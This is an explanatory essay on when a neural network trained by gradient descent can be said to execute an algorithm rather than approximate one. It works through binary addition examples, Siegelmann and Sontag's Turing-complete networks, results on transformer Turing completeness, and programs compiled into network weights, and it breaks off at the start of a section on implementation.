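# Executing, learning and approximating algorithms: when a network trained by gradient descent can be said to run a program

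## What is the difference between executing an algorithm, learning one and approximating its results?

An algorithm is a finite set of exact rules that turns any valid input into an output through definite steps. Long addition is an algorithm, and so is the procedure a computer uses to put a list of names in order. A programmer can write such rules down for a machine to follow. An artificial neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, which engineers do not normally choose themselves. Instead, they supply example questions with the right answers, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent changes the numbers a little at a time until the network's answers match. Networks made this way can add, sort lists and find short routes, and people often say that such a network "has learned the algorithm".

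A system executes an algorithm if it passes through states that correspond to the algorithm's steps, each bringing about the next, on any valid input that memory and time allow. It approximates an algorithm if its outputs are close to the algorithm's outputs, or usually equal to them, regardless of what happens in between. Learning means that the system got its abilities from examples, and a system that did so may execute an algorithm or only approximate one. This difference matters because a proof that an algorithm is correct covers every machine that executes it, even on inputs that nobody has tried. The proof doesn't extend to an approximation, so the only evidence for its accuracy comes from the inputs on which someone has checked it.

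### Functions, algorithms and programs

A mathematical function pairs each input with an output. Addition pairs 11 and 6 with 17, whether a child or a computer does the sum. An algorithm is a way of getting from the input to the output, and one function may have many algorithms. Dawson (2013) points out in *Mind Body World* that there are infinitely more functions than programs, so most functions have no algorithm, though nearly all the functions anyone wants are computable.

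A program is an algorithm written in a form that some machine can run. The standard theoretical machine is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one cell at a time on an unbounded tape. Its program is a table that specifies what to do next for each internal state and each symbol under the reading head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes this table as a finite set of routine mechanical instructions. *The Myth of the Turing Machine* gives a four-state table for adding two numbers. Each number is written as a string of 1s, with a 0 between the two strings, so 2 + 3 appears as 110111. The machine moves right, changes the 0 to a 1, continues to the end, erases the last 1 and returns, leaving 11111. It never carries, because this notation has no columns.

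The boundary between one algorithm and another is less clear than these definitions suggest. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two textbook versions of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, while the other takes the remainder on division in a single step. Every program that implements the subtracting version also implements the remainder version, since repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse is not true, because a program can find remainders by other means. So algorithms do not divide programs into separate groups, since a loosely specified algorithm covers all the programs of a stricter one as well as others. Anyone who asks whether a network executes "the" addition algorithm therefore has to say how detailed the description of that algorithm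 is.

### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units usually form layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs, and the last layer gives the answer. Once the designer has chosen the layout and the functions, the rest of the network's behaviour depends on the weights.

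Gradient descent finds the weights. It starts from arbitrary values and measures how wrong the network's answers are on the examples. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Each step replaces *w* by *w* − η·∂*E*/∂*w*, where *w* is a weight, *E* is the error and η is a small number that sets the step size. The procedure repeats this step many times.

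For example, a single linear unit can receive two numbers, *x* and *y*, and output *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y*, with both weights starting at 0.9. For 11 and 6 it outputs 15.3, which is 1.7 below the correct sum of 17. The slope of the squared error *E* is 2 × (−1.7) × 11 = −37.4 for the first weight and 2 × (−1.7) × 6 = −20.4 for the second. Both slopes are negative, so both weights should rise. With a learning rate of η = 0.001, they become 0.9374 and 0.9204, and the output rises to about 15.8. More examples and more steps push both weights towards 1. The procedure uses inputs, correct answers and slopes, but no rule about columns or carrying.

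### One sum, done in different ways

Computers represent numbers in binary, which uses the digits (bits) 0 and 1 and columns worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on from the right. In this notation 11 is 1011 and 6 is 0110. The school method of addition also works in binary, and all its rules fit in a table of eight rows.

| Upper digit | Lower digit | Carry coming in | Digit to write | Carry going out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
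| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The carry rule starts at the rightmost column with a carry of 0. It applies the matching row, moves one column left with the new carry, and repeats until the columns run out, then writes the last carry in front. For 1011 + 0110, the rightmost column has 1 and 0, so the rule writes 1 and carries 0. The next column has 1 and 1, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The third column has 0 and 1 plus the carry of 1, so it again writes 0 and carries 1. The same happens in the leftmost column, which has 1 and 0 plus the carry. With the last carry in front, the result is 10001, or 17.

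A lookup table does the same job with no arithmetic. There are 16 four-bit numbers, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, and somebody works out and stores every sum beforehand. To add 1011 and 0110, the machine finds the row for that pair and reads off 10001.

The last method is a smooth formula, of the kind a unit with a curved response computes:

S(*x*, *y*) = 150 · tanh((*x* + *y*) / 150), rounded to the nearest whole number.

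The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero and flattens out towards 1. Suppose someone fits the formula to four-bit sums and stops once every rounded answer is right, for which a value of 150 is enough. The formula then gives 16.93 for 11 + 6, which rounds to 17, and 29.6 for the largest four-bit sum, 15 + 15, which rounds to 30. The carry rule, the lookup table and the rounded formula agree on all 256 inputs, so nobody can tell them apart by checking only their answers to four-bit sums.

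To add the five-bit numbers 10110 and 01101 (22 + 13), the carry rule makes one more pass through the same eight rows and gives 100011, which is 35. The lookup table has no row for this pair. It covers only 256 of the 1,024 pairs of five-bit numbers, those in which both numbers begin with a zero, and somebody would have to add the other 768 by hand. Each further bit multiplies the size of the table by four, so a table for 32-bit numbers would need about 18 quintillion rows. The formula gives 34.38, which rounds to 34, and nothing in the output shows that this is wrong. The rounded answer is correct for sums up to 32 and wrong for all larger sums, which account for 465 of the 1,024 pairs. Because the curve flattens out, the formula can never give a number above 150.

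Fitting can produce a unit that still works on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Once its two weights have reached exactly 1, the linear unit gives the right sum for numbers of any length that the hardware can represent. It uses the addition built into every unit and does not carry digits.

### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn needed to distinguish cases like these because a computer model of the mind can match people's answers but work quite differently. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they do so by the same algorithm. *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (Rosenberg and Mackintosh, 1974) discussed the distinction a decade before Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984) made it a central problem of the field. On four-bit inputs, the carry rule, the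 table and the formula are all weakly equivalent, but no two of them are strongly equivalent.

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives an even smaller case. A network turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It may double the input and then add two, add one and then double, or have memorised the four answers. The first two methods give the same output for every number, so testing the network on more inputs could not distinguish between them. For an input of 3, they differ only in the intermediate result, which is 6 for the first method and 4 for the second.

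Pylyshyn's own standard, sameness of algorithm, is stricter than it may sound. In the book's chapter on *Constraining Functional Architecture*, he holds that every algorithm presupposes some functional architecture, meaning the set of operations a machine performs without building them from simpler ones. A machine that can fetch an item by its address looks up an entry in roughly the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine imitating this must move along its tape, and the number of steps grows as the square of the number of stored items. For Pylyshyn, the imitation does not directly execute the same algorithm. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) therefore renames his relation "hard" equivalence, because it requires both the algorithm and the architecture to match, and uses "strong" for a relation looser than sameness of algorithm. For trained networks, the useful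 notion lies between those two and requires the same algorithm but allows any architecture that can run it.

Growth in the number of steps also gives a partial test of whether two processes share an algorithm. Pylyshyn argued that they cannot if one takes a fixed time on every input while the other takes longer as inputs grow. This separates the lookup table, which takes one step for any pair, from the carry rule, which takes one step for each column. He considered the condition necessary but not sufficient, and hoped that psychologists could apply it to people by measuring reaction times. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* disputes this, arguing that no such evidence can favour one computational model over another unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state. Timing is even less useful for an ordinary layered network, which does the same amount of arithmetic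 on every input it accepts, whether its weights amount to a carry rule or a memorised table.

### Marr's three levels

The British neuroscientist David Marr made a closely related and now more familiar division, into three levels at which any information-processing system can be described. The computational level describes the function the system computes. Despite its name, it doesn't describe how the computation proceeds. The algorithmic level describes the steps and the notation they use, here the eight rows and binary digits. The implementational level describes the physical parts, such as transistors, neurons or pencil marks. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, a chapter by Michael Dawson, assigns a formal vocabulary to the first level, a procedural one to the second and a physical one to the third. Weak equivalence is agreement at the computational level, and strong equivalence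 also requires agreement at the algorithmic level.

Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), uses a slightly different set of levels and illustrates why we need more than one with a pocket calculator. If the printing is faint, the explanation is electrical or mechanical. If the calculator finds the logarithm of 1 unusually quickly, the explanation is its method, which may be to look up an answer that someone computed in advance. If the last digit is off by one, the cause may be the size of the registers that hold the numbers.

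*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, treats the steps from physical device to algorithm and from algorithm to function as many-to-one maps. Many devices can implement the same algorithm, and many algorithms can compute the same function. Knowing which function a network computes is therefore not enough to identify its algorithm, so a perfect score cannot by itself show how the network achieved it.

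### Origin, medium and manner of running

Three questions about a procedure are independent: how it came about (written or learned), what holds it (code or a network), and how it runs (step by step or by some other route). Arguments about learned algorithms often treat them as a single question. The first two give four combinations, and adders can be examples of all four.

| | Held in code | Held in weights |
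|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | The carry rule, typed in as a program | A network whose weights a person has chosen so that its units apply the carry rule |
| An automatic process found it | An adder that a computer hits upon while trying out candidate programs against worked sums (program synthesis) | A network that gradient descent has fitted to worked sums |

Networks with hand-set weights are the least familiar of these, but one that applies the carry rule to a single column is easy to build. Let *s* be the sum of the upper digit, the lower digit and the incoming carry, so that *s* is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and write R for the ReLU function. Then the outgoing carry is R(*s* − 1) − R(*s* − 2), and the digit to write is *s* minus twice that carry. For *s* = 3, the carry is 2 − 1 = 1 and the digit is 3 − 2 = 1, as in the last of the eight rows. Four copies in a chain, each passing its carry to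 the next, add any two four-bit numbers exactly. The resulting network uses the carrying method taught in school, without any training.

*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) uses the same method to convert essentially any circuit into a ReLU network. It replaces each gate with a small group of units, and the network reproduces the circuit exactly. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) builds whole algorithms into layers, including bitonic sorting, which puts a list in order by a fixed pattern of comparisons. Comparisons that do not depend on one another can share a layer, and loops that must run in sequence become successive layers. However, the sizes of all quantities must be known when the network is built, and the depth of any recursion cannot exceed the number of layers. According to the paper, most algorithms cannot be compiled into such a network.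 This is consistent with the result about circuits, because a circuit also has a fixed number of inputs. The four-column adder, for example, has no input for a fifth bit. To handle longer numbers, it needs more copies of the column or a loop that reuses a single column, which recurrent networks provide.

A procedure's cell in the table does not determine how it runs. A programmer can write the 256-row lookup table or the tanh formula as code, and neither will perform a carry. Training might in principle produce the same weights as the hand-built adder. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, observes that code and networks are both long sequences of instructions that a machine carries out one after another, and that the large differences appear when people try to construct, understand or verify them. Any network on a computer executes an algorithm that multiplies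 its weights by its inputs and adds up the products. The dispute is over whether, in doing this arithmetic, it also executes another algorithm, such as the carry rule.

### What "the network learned the algorithm" can mean

In its weakest sense, the sentence means that the network gives the right answers on a test set, a collection of examples held back from training. For a network that adds four-bit numbers, this might be fifty pairs of numbers. The claim is easy to check, and it is the kind usually studied in statistical learning theory, which judges a learner by its average error on inputs drawn from some distribution. The tanh formula satisfies it perfectly. The claim can also help explain the network. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that knowing which symbolic system a network approximates gives insight into why the network behaves as it does,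 and one can know which system it approximates without knowing the network's steps.

People may instead mean that the network gives the right answer on every valid input, of any length that memory and time allow. This is weak equivalence to the algorithm, and the tanh formula fails it at 33. One wrong sum refutes the claim, but testing cannot establish it because there is always a longer number to try. Support has to come from a proof about the network's weights or from a theory of exact learning, which concerns when examples can lead a learner to be correct on every input. The unit with two weights of exactly 1 meets this standard on hardware that can hold the numbers, and the proof is one line of algebra.

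The most demanding reading is that the network reaches its answers by following the algorithm's steps. The hand-built network of four columns does add by carrying, even though it cannot accept a fifth bit. The unit with weights of 1 is never wrong, but it does not carry. No number of answers can show whether a network carries, so an investigator has to examine what happens between input and output. For the carry rule, that means finding out whether some internal state stands for the carry, and whether changing that state from 0 to 1 in the middle of a sum changes the next digit as the eight rows require.

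## Does it settle the matter that neural networks and Turing machines can simulate each other?

A well-known result in the theory of computation seems to make it unnecessary to look inside a network for a carry. Neural networks and Turing machines can simulate each other, meaning that each can reproduce the other's successive states under some encoding. People who rely on this result usually argue along these lines:

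1. For every Turing machine, there is a neural network that simulates it.
2. For every neural network whose weights a computer can store, there is a Turing machine that simulates it.
3. Every algorithm can run on some Turing machine.
4. So every algorithm can run on some neural network, and every neural network is equivalent to some algorithm.

Neural networks and Turing machines can simulate each other, under assumptions about memory and precision. It doesn't follow that the distinction between a network and an algorithm is empty, as some conclude, or that networks can learn any algorithm, as others conclude.

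### A stack in a single number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks, in which the units' outputs feed back into the network at the next moment, can simulate Turing machines. Researchers had known since the 1940s that threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, can imitate logic gates. But a fixed number of threshold units has a fixed number of joint states, so such a network can only be a finite automaton, a machine with a limited set of states and no tape. Jordan Pollack had designed a universal network with finitely many units, but it multiplied the units' outputs together. He left open whether the multiplication was necessary, and Siegelmann and Sontag showed that weighted sums are enough.

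Their units can output any fraction between 0 and 1. Each unit adds a constant to its weighted sum and clips the result:

clip(*x*) = 0 if *x* < 0; *x* if 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1; 1 if *x* > 1.

A fraction can have any number of digits, so one unit can hold an unlimited amount of data. The proof uses this to store a stack, a list of bits that a machine can read, extend ("push") or shorten ("pop") only at the top. In an improved version of the proof, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, represent a stack with bits *b*₁, *b*₂, *b*₃ and so on, from the top down, by the number

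*q* = (2*b*₁ + 1)/4 + (2*b*₂ + 1)/4² + (2*b*₃ + 1)/4³ + …

In base 4, this writes each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. An empty stack has the value 0. Each stack operation needs only a weighted sum and a clip. For a stack with 1 on top and 0 below it, *q* is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, and the operations work as follows.

| Operation | Formula | Result for *q* = 13/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | clip(4*q* − 2) | clip(5/4) = 1 |
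| Test whether anything is there | clip(4*q*) | clip(13/4) = 1, so the stack is not empty |
| Pop | 4*q* − (2·top + 1) | 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, the stack 0 |
| Push a bit *b* | *q*/4 + (2*b* + 1)/4 | For *b* = 1: 13/64 + 3/4 = 61/64, the stack 1, 1, 0 |

In the base-4 code, a stack with 0 on top always lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top lies between 3/4 and 1. The reading formula rises from 0 to 1 inside the gap. Ordinary binary fractions leave no such fixed gap. The stack 1, 0, 0, 0 would be 0.1000 and the stack 0, 1, 1, 1 would be 0.0111, and the difference between two such numbers shrinks toward zero as the stacks get longer. A unit with a continuous response cannot reliably output 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Siegelmann and Sontag (1993), in *Analog computation Via Neural Networks*, use a similar code and note that the network never has to distinguish two very close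 numbers.

### From two stacks to a universal network

Two stacks can represent a tape. One holds the cells to the left of the reading head, with the nearest cell on top. The other holds the cell under the head and everything to its right. Suppose the tape reads 1011 and the head is on the third cell. From the top down, the left stack holds 0, 1, encoded as 7/16, and the right stack holds 1, 1, encoded as 15/16. If the rule in the machine's table is to change this 1 to a 0 and move right, the network pops the right stack, which becomes 3/4, and pushes a 0 onto the left stack, which becomes 23/64. The left stack now holds 0, 0, 1, and the head is on the last cell. To move left, the network replaces the top bit of the right stack and then moves the top bit of the left stack onto it.

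A separate group of units holds the machine's internal state, and the weights between the units encode its table. The network also has to choose between operations, for example between popping a stack and leaving it alone. Multiplying by a switch would do this, but these units cannot multiply two outputs together. Siegelmann and Sontag instead use a control signal *c*, which is 1 for a pop and 0 otherwise, and compute the new value of the stack as

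clip( clip(4*q* − 2·top + 3*c* − 4) + clip(*q* − *c*) ).

When *c* is 1, the first inner term is the pop formula and the second is 0. When *c* is 0, the first term is negative, so the clip sets it to 0, and the second term leaves *q* unchanged.

If the Turing machine takes *T* steps, the 1992 network takes about 4*T* steps plus a number proportional to the length of the input. The 1991 network was far slower because it stored numbers as tallies. Its slowdown was exponential, according to a note attached to Siegelmann and Sontag's 1991 paper.

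Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on their tape. Applying the construction to one of these gives a universal network, whose weights stay the same whatever program it runs. Such a network doesn't have to be large. The 1991 version had fewer than 100,000 units and the 1992 version had 1,058. *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality* (Siegelmann and Margenstern, 1999) reports that the 1995 journal version of the proof needed 886, and that other researchers reduced the number to 96 and then to 25. Siegelmann and Margenstern needed only nine units, but of a more powerful kind that can multiply.

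These networks execute a Turing machine's program rather than just matching its answers. Their designers can say which unit holds each stack and which units hold the machine's state, and each update produces the machine's next configuration.

### The cost in precision

Each symbol on a stack takes one base-4 digit, or two bits. The common 32-bit format for fractional numbers has a 24-bit significand, the part that holds the digits, so a unit using this format can store about 12 symbols. Rounding erases any beyond that. A stack of a million symbols would need a number with two million bits.

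Popping also multiplies any existing error by four. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.256 after four pops, which is larger than the gap between a stack with 0 on top and one with 1 on top. Siegelmann and Margenstern present the network as a mathematical model that need not describe reality. They add that, with noise, such networks are typically no more powerful than finite automata.

An ordinary computer also has finite memory, yet we still say it can execute long addition. The comparison partly supports saying the same of the network, because the network's weights do not depend on the length of the tape. Giving the units more digits lengthens the tape without changing the program, just as adding memory does for a computer. But a computer's memory cell only has to distinguish two values, no matter how many other cells there are, whereas one quantity in the network has to become four times more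 accurate with every additional symbol.

### From networks back to Turing machines

Simulating a network with a Turing machine is simpler. If the weights and the units' starting values are fractions, every update consists of multiplying, adding and clipping fractions, which a Turing machine can do exactly. Siegelmann and Sontag called this obvious in 1991, and in 1993 stated that the simulation takes at most polynomial time.

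The equivalence holds only if the weights are restricted to fractions. A real-valued weight might have infinitely many unrelated digits, and a network could read answers from them. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1993 that networks with real weights can decide, in exponential time, even questions that no Turing machine can decide. A single irrational weight is enough. But a digital computer stores each weight with a finite number of digits, so this exception does not apply to any network that runs on one.

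### Universal approximation

Another theorem often appears in the same arguments. It concerns approximation, and Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *Some Recent Results on Computing With "Neural Nets"*, treat it as a separate subject from what networks can compute. George Cybenko proved a well-known version in 1989. Take any continuous function *f* on a bounded region, such as all inputs between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε above zero. Then there is a network with a single layer of S-shaped units between input and output that stays within the tolerance throughout the region:

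|*f*(*x*) − Σ *v*ᵢ · *s*(*w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)| < ε,

where *s* is the S-shaped function and *v*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the network's adjustable numbers.

For sums of numbers from 0 to 15, every rounded answer is correct if the network's error is at most 0.4. That guarantee does not cover inputs outside the range, such as 16 + 16. A larger range may require different weights and more units, so the theorem guarantees a network for each range but not a single network that can add any two numbers. The tanh formula in the previous section, which fails beyond 32, is the kind of network the theorem guarantees.

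The theorem also does not cover repeated use of an approximation. Suppose a network approximates the pop operation to within 0.001. The first pop may introduce an error of 0.001, and the second multiplies that error by four and may add another 0.001. After five pops the error can reach 0.341. Siegelmann and Sontag's network avoids this because, with enough digits, its units compute each operation exactly.

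### Transformers with growing resources

Most large language models today are transformers rather than recurrent networks. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces the next one, then runs again with that token added to the end of the sequence. In its attention layers, each position gathers information from other positions, giving more weight to those whose contents better match a query computed from its own. The context window is the largest number of tokens the transformer can take in at once.

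Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that transformers are Turing-complete as a class, meaning that anything a Turing machine can compute, some transformer can compute too. Their transformer produces one list of numbers for each step of the Turing machine, recording the machine's state and the symbol under its head. To produce the next list, one layer looks up the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move in the machine's table. An attention layer then calculates the head's new position from the record of its moves. A final attention layer finds the last time the head was on that cell and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there. The transformer therefore reconstructs each cell from the machine's history when the head returns to it, instead of storing the tape.

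The construction needs only one encoder layer, which processes the input, and three decoder layers, which produce the output. For a machine with *Q* states and *S* symbols, each list has 2*Q* + 4*S* + 11 numbers, which is 31 for four states and three symbols.

The proof assumes "hard" attention, which selects only the best match, whereas real transformers spread their attention over many positions. It also assumes unlimited precision, which the transformer uses to label positions. With fixed precision there are finitely many labels, so they just enlarge the alphabet. Pérez and colleagues showed that the output then depends only on the proportions in which the labelled symbols occur, and that such transformers are not Turing-complete.

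Later work weakened these assumptions. In 2024, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal adapted the proof to the decoder-only design of current language models, using chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. Their construction needs precision that grows only as the logarithm of the number of tokens. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that it also makes some changes to the standard architecture. The 2026 paper uses the ordinary, spread-out form of attention, and the precision of its attention weights grows as the logarithm of a logarithm, which in base 2 is only about 5 for a trillion steps.

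A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. Chain of thought matters because each additional token brings another pass through the layers. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) summarises known results showing that, without chain of thought, transformers can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. If the intermediate text may grow polynomially with the input, they can solve every problem that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time.

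Li and Wang's own theorem doesn't require precision to grow. For any Turing machine, they construct a transformer with a fixed number of weights and bits per weight that simulates the machine on inputs of any length if the context window is long enough. The window holds the tape as a queue, with the oldest token at the front and new tokens added at the back. Its length only has to grow with the number of tape cells the machine uses, which can be far smaller than the number of steps. The number of generated tokens grows with the number of steps times the number of cells. Like Pérez and colleagues, they assume hard attention.

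*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) seems to contradict Li and Wang, because it contains a theorem that no fixed-precision transformer can be Turing-complete. The difference appears to come from how the two papers treat position labels. In the 2026 paper, rounding makes the labels repeat as the input grows, so the transformer can no longer distinguish distant positions. Li and Wang use an explicit formula to adjust the labels to the length of the window and leave every other parameter unchanged. Whether the result still counts as the same transformer is partly a matter of definition.

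### One fixed model and the software around it

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, a paper on context management, object that most of these proofs concern a family of transformers, with a larger window or more precise numbers for longer inputs, rather than a single transformer. A language model in use has a fixed window and fixed precision, and when a text outgrows the window, other software decides which tokens the model receives. Cui and colleagues show that this software largely determines what the whole system can compute.

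If the software replaces older text with a summary of limited length, the system is no more powerful than a machine with a fixed amount of memory. Such a system cannot check whether three binary numbers of any length, written one after another, satisfy *x* + *y* = *z*. Checking the sum would take only one bit of memory for the carry if the digits arrived column by column, but here the machine would have to store all of *x* while it reads *y*. If the software slides the window along the text and appends each new token to the far end, the system has the power of a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the input. With an external memory that the model can read and write, the system can be Turing-complete. If the software can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does.

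*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) applied the sliding method to gemini-1.5-pro-001, a model that Google had already trained. A loop gives the first symbols of a long string to the model, appends the model's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol, so every symbol eventually reaches the front. A window of two symbols is enough to simulate any Turing machine, as long as the model can sometimes output two symbols at once, which lets the string grow. The method is slow. On a string of *n* symbols, moving the simulated head one cell to the left takes 2*n* rounds, and the number of rounds for a move to the right grows as *n*³.

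For a small universal Turing machine, this comes to 2,027 rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols. The researchers gave the model one fixed instruction and had it always choose the most probable token. They report that it applied all 2,027 rules correctly and conclude that the model with this loop is a general-purpose computer.

Here a finite test supports a claim about infinitely many inputs. Each of the model's answers depends on only two symbols, so the 2,027 rules cover every step of every possible run, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same pair. But since the loop supplies the memory and the researchers supplied the rules, the model only has to act as a lookup table with 2,027 rows. This is not demanding. Cui and colleagues prove that for any table that turns two symbols into one, some transformer with a two-token window reproduces it. The experiment shows that training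 had enabled the model to follow a long set of rules, but not how the model adds or sorts when nobody provides the rules.

The main results differ in which resource has to grow.

| Work | Precision | Context window | What the system can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Unlimited | Grows with the input and the number of steps | Whatever a Turing machine can |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Grows as the logarithm of the number of tokens | Grows with the input and the number of steps | Whatever a Turing machine can |
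| Li and Wang | Fixed | Grows with the tape cells used | Whatever a Turing machine can |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed, with a loop that appends one or two symbols | Whatever a Turing machine can |
| Cui and colleagues, appending one token at a time | Fixed | Fixed | Whatever a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input |
| Cui and colleagues, summarising | Fixed | Fixed | At most what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can |

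### Programs compiled into weights

Engineers have also put particular programs into transformers by calculating the weights directly. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions match what the layers of a transformer do. Some instructions make each position select other positions and combine their contents, as attention does, and others compute something at each position separately. To reverse a word of *n* letters, for example, position *i* selects position *n* + 1 − *i* and copies its letter. A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights. *Loom* (2026) notes that Tracr is meant for interpretability research, where it helps to have networks whose algorithm is known in advance.

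With Tracr, each program needs its own weights. Other designs build an interpreter into the weights and supply the program as data. *Loom* describes an earlier transformer by Giannou and colleagues that executes SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is not positive. In principle, this is enough for any computation. Tzamos built an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run, into a transformer with seven layers and only 36 numbers per position. Its program arrives as input tokens, and the record of the run grows as it proceeds. *Loom*'s own transformer keeps the program in an internal state of fixed size. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) combines these methods in a proof, where one part of the network writes a stored program into the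 context and a fixed interpreter decodes and executes it.

Some recent projects add such machinery to existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two, QwenPU and Qwenputer, that compile a processor into the language model Qwen3.5-4B. LM2 goes further and compiles a second trained network into the host model. That network is trained to keep its numbers within limits that let the host reproduce its calculations exactly. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) inserts exact digital circuits into pretrained models without any gradient training. The circuits add less than 0.06 per cent to the model's arithmetic if the software skips connections whose weights are zero. The paper concedes that calling a Python interpreter is simpler where the surrounding software allows it. It recommends compiled circuits for settings that forbid outside code, and as a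 way to test whether a pretrained transformer can execute a multi-step algorithm by itself.

A neural network of this kind has some weights that engineers calculated, each for a known purpose, and others that gradient descent produced, for which nobody has a comparable list of purposes. Both are stored in the same file, and the network uses them in the same arithmetic on the same hardware.

### Why the conclusions do not follow

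Networks and Turing machines can simulate each other, but this does not make the distinction between networks and algorithms empty, because simulation preserves the differences that matter here. A Turing machine that simulates the tanh formula still gives 34 for 22 + 13, and one that simulates the carry rule still gives 35. If mutual simulation abolished the difference between executing addition and approximating it, it would do so for programs as well as networks, and nobody could say that an addition program that answers 34 has a bug.

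The equivalence is also between two classes, so it doesn't show whether a particular trained network executes a given algorithm. Python can express every algorithm, but that is no evidence that a particular Python file sorts a list. Likewise, the existence of a network that executes the carry rule is no evidence that a given network does.

The computer that runs a network does exact matrix arithmetic, so in that sense every network runs an algorithm. But this is equally true of a network with random weights, so it doesn't help decide whether a network carries digits when it adds. Siegelmann and Sontag's network uses this arithmetic to run a second algorithm, and its designers can point to the units that hold that algorithm's data. For a trained network, someone has to discover how its parts correspond to those of an algorithm. There must also be limits on what counts as a correspondence,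 because otherwise almost any system would implement almost any algorithm.

Proving that suitable weights exist does not provide a method of finding them, so it does not show that networks can learn any algorithm. Siegelmann and Sontag say at the start of their 1991 paper that they are "ignoring issues of training and practicality of implementation". Pérez and colleagues warn that Turing completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice, and Cui and colleagues make the same point about transformers. Li and Wang remark that one could design a transformer to run Levin's universal search, a general method of solving problems by trying out programs, and that a single transformer can therefore in principle express a form of general reasoning. But a person would have chosen that transformer's algorithm and worked out its weights.

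The stack construction shows why weights that execute a program can be hard to learn by gradient descent. The weights have to be exact, whereas gradient descent usually stops near a value. If the weight in the pop formula is 4.01 instead of 4, two pops reduce the stack 1, 0 to about 0.035 when it should be 0. The test for an empty stack then gives 0.14, which is neither a yes nor a no. The clip function causes another difficulty. Reading the top of that stack gives clip(5/4) = 1, and a small change to the weights still gives 1, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the weights. Other weights might execute the same program and be easier to reach, but the simulation theorem doesn't identify them or guarantee that they exist. Even a perfect search would need examples that favour the right algorithm over its rivals, and Gold's theorem and related results show that this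 is impossible for some classes of problem.

The argument does establish that nothing in principle prevents a network from running a program. The universal network with 25 units only adds weighted numbers and clips them, yet with enough precision it can run any program. This refutes some critics' claim that a network can only interpolate between its examples because all it does is add up weighted numbers. If a trained network fails to execute an algorithm, the cause must be something more specific, such as its training, its layout, or the memory and precision available to it.

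The same equivalence limits what anyone can find out about networks in general. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that no procedure can decide, for every network of their kind, whether a given unit will ever output 0, because such a procedure would also decide whether any Turing machine eventually halts. With fixed precision, a network has finitely many states, so one could in principle answer the question by running it until a state repeats. But 25 units with 24 bits each have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ states, too many for any computer to go through.

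## What makes it true that a network implements one algorithm rather than another?

The simplest answer is that a system implements an algorithm if someone can map each of the system's states to a state of the algorithm so that the system's changes follow the algorithm's rules. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace this mapping account to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam later became one of its best-known critics because, without further conditions, it counts far too many systems as implementing an algorithm.

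### Adding with a cup of coffee

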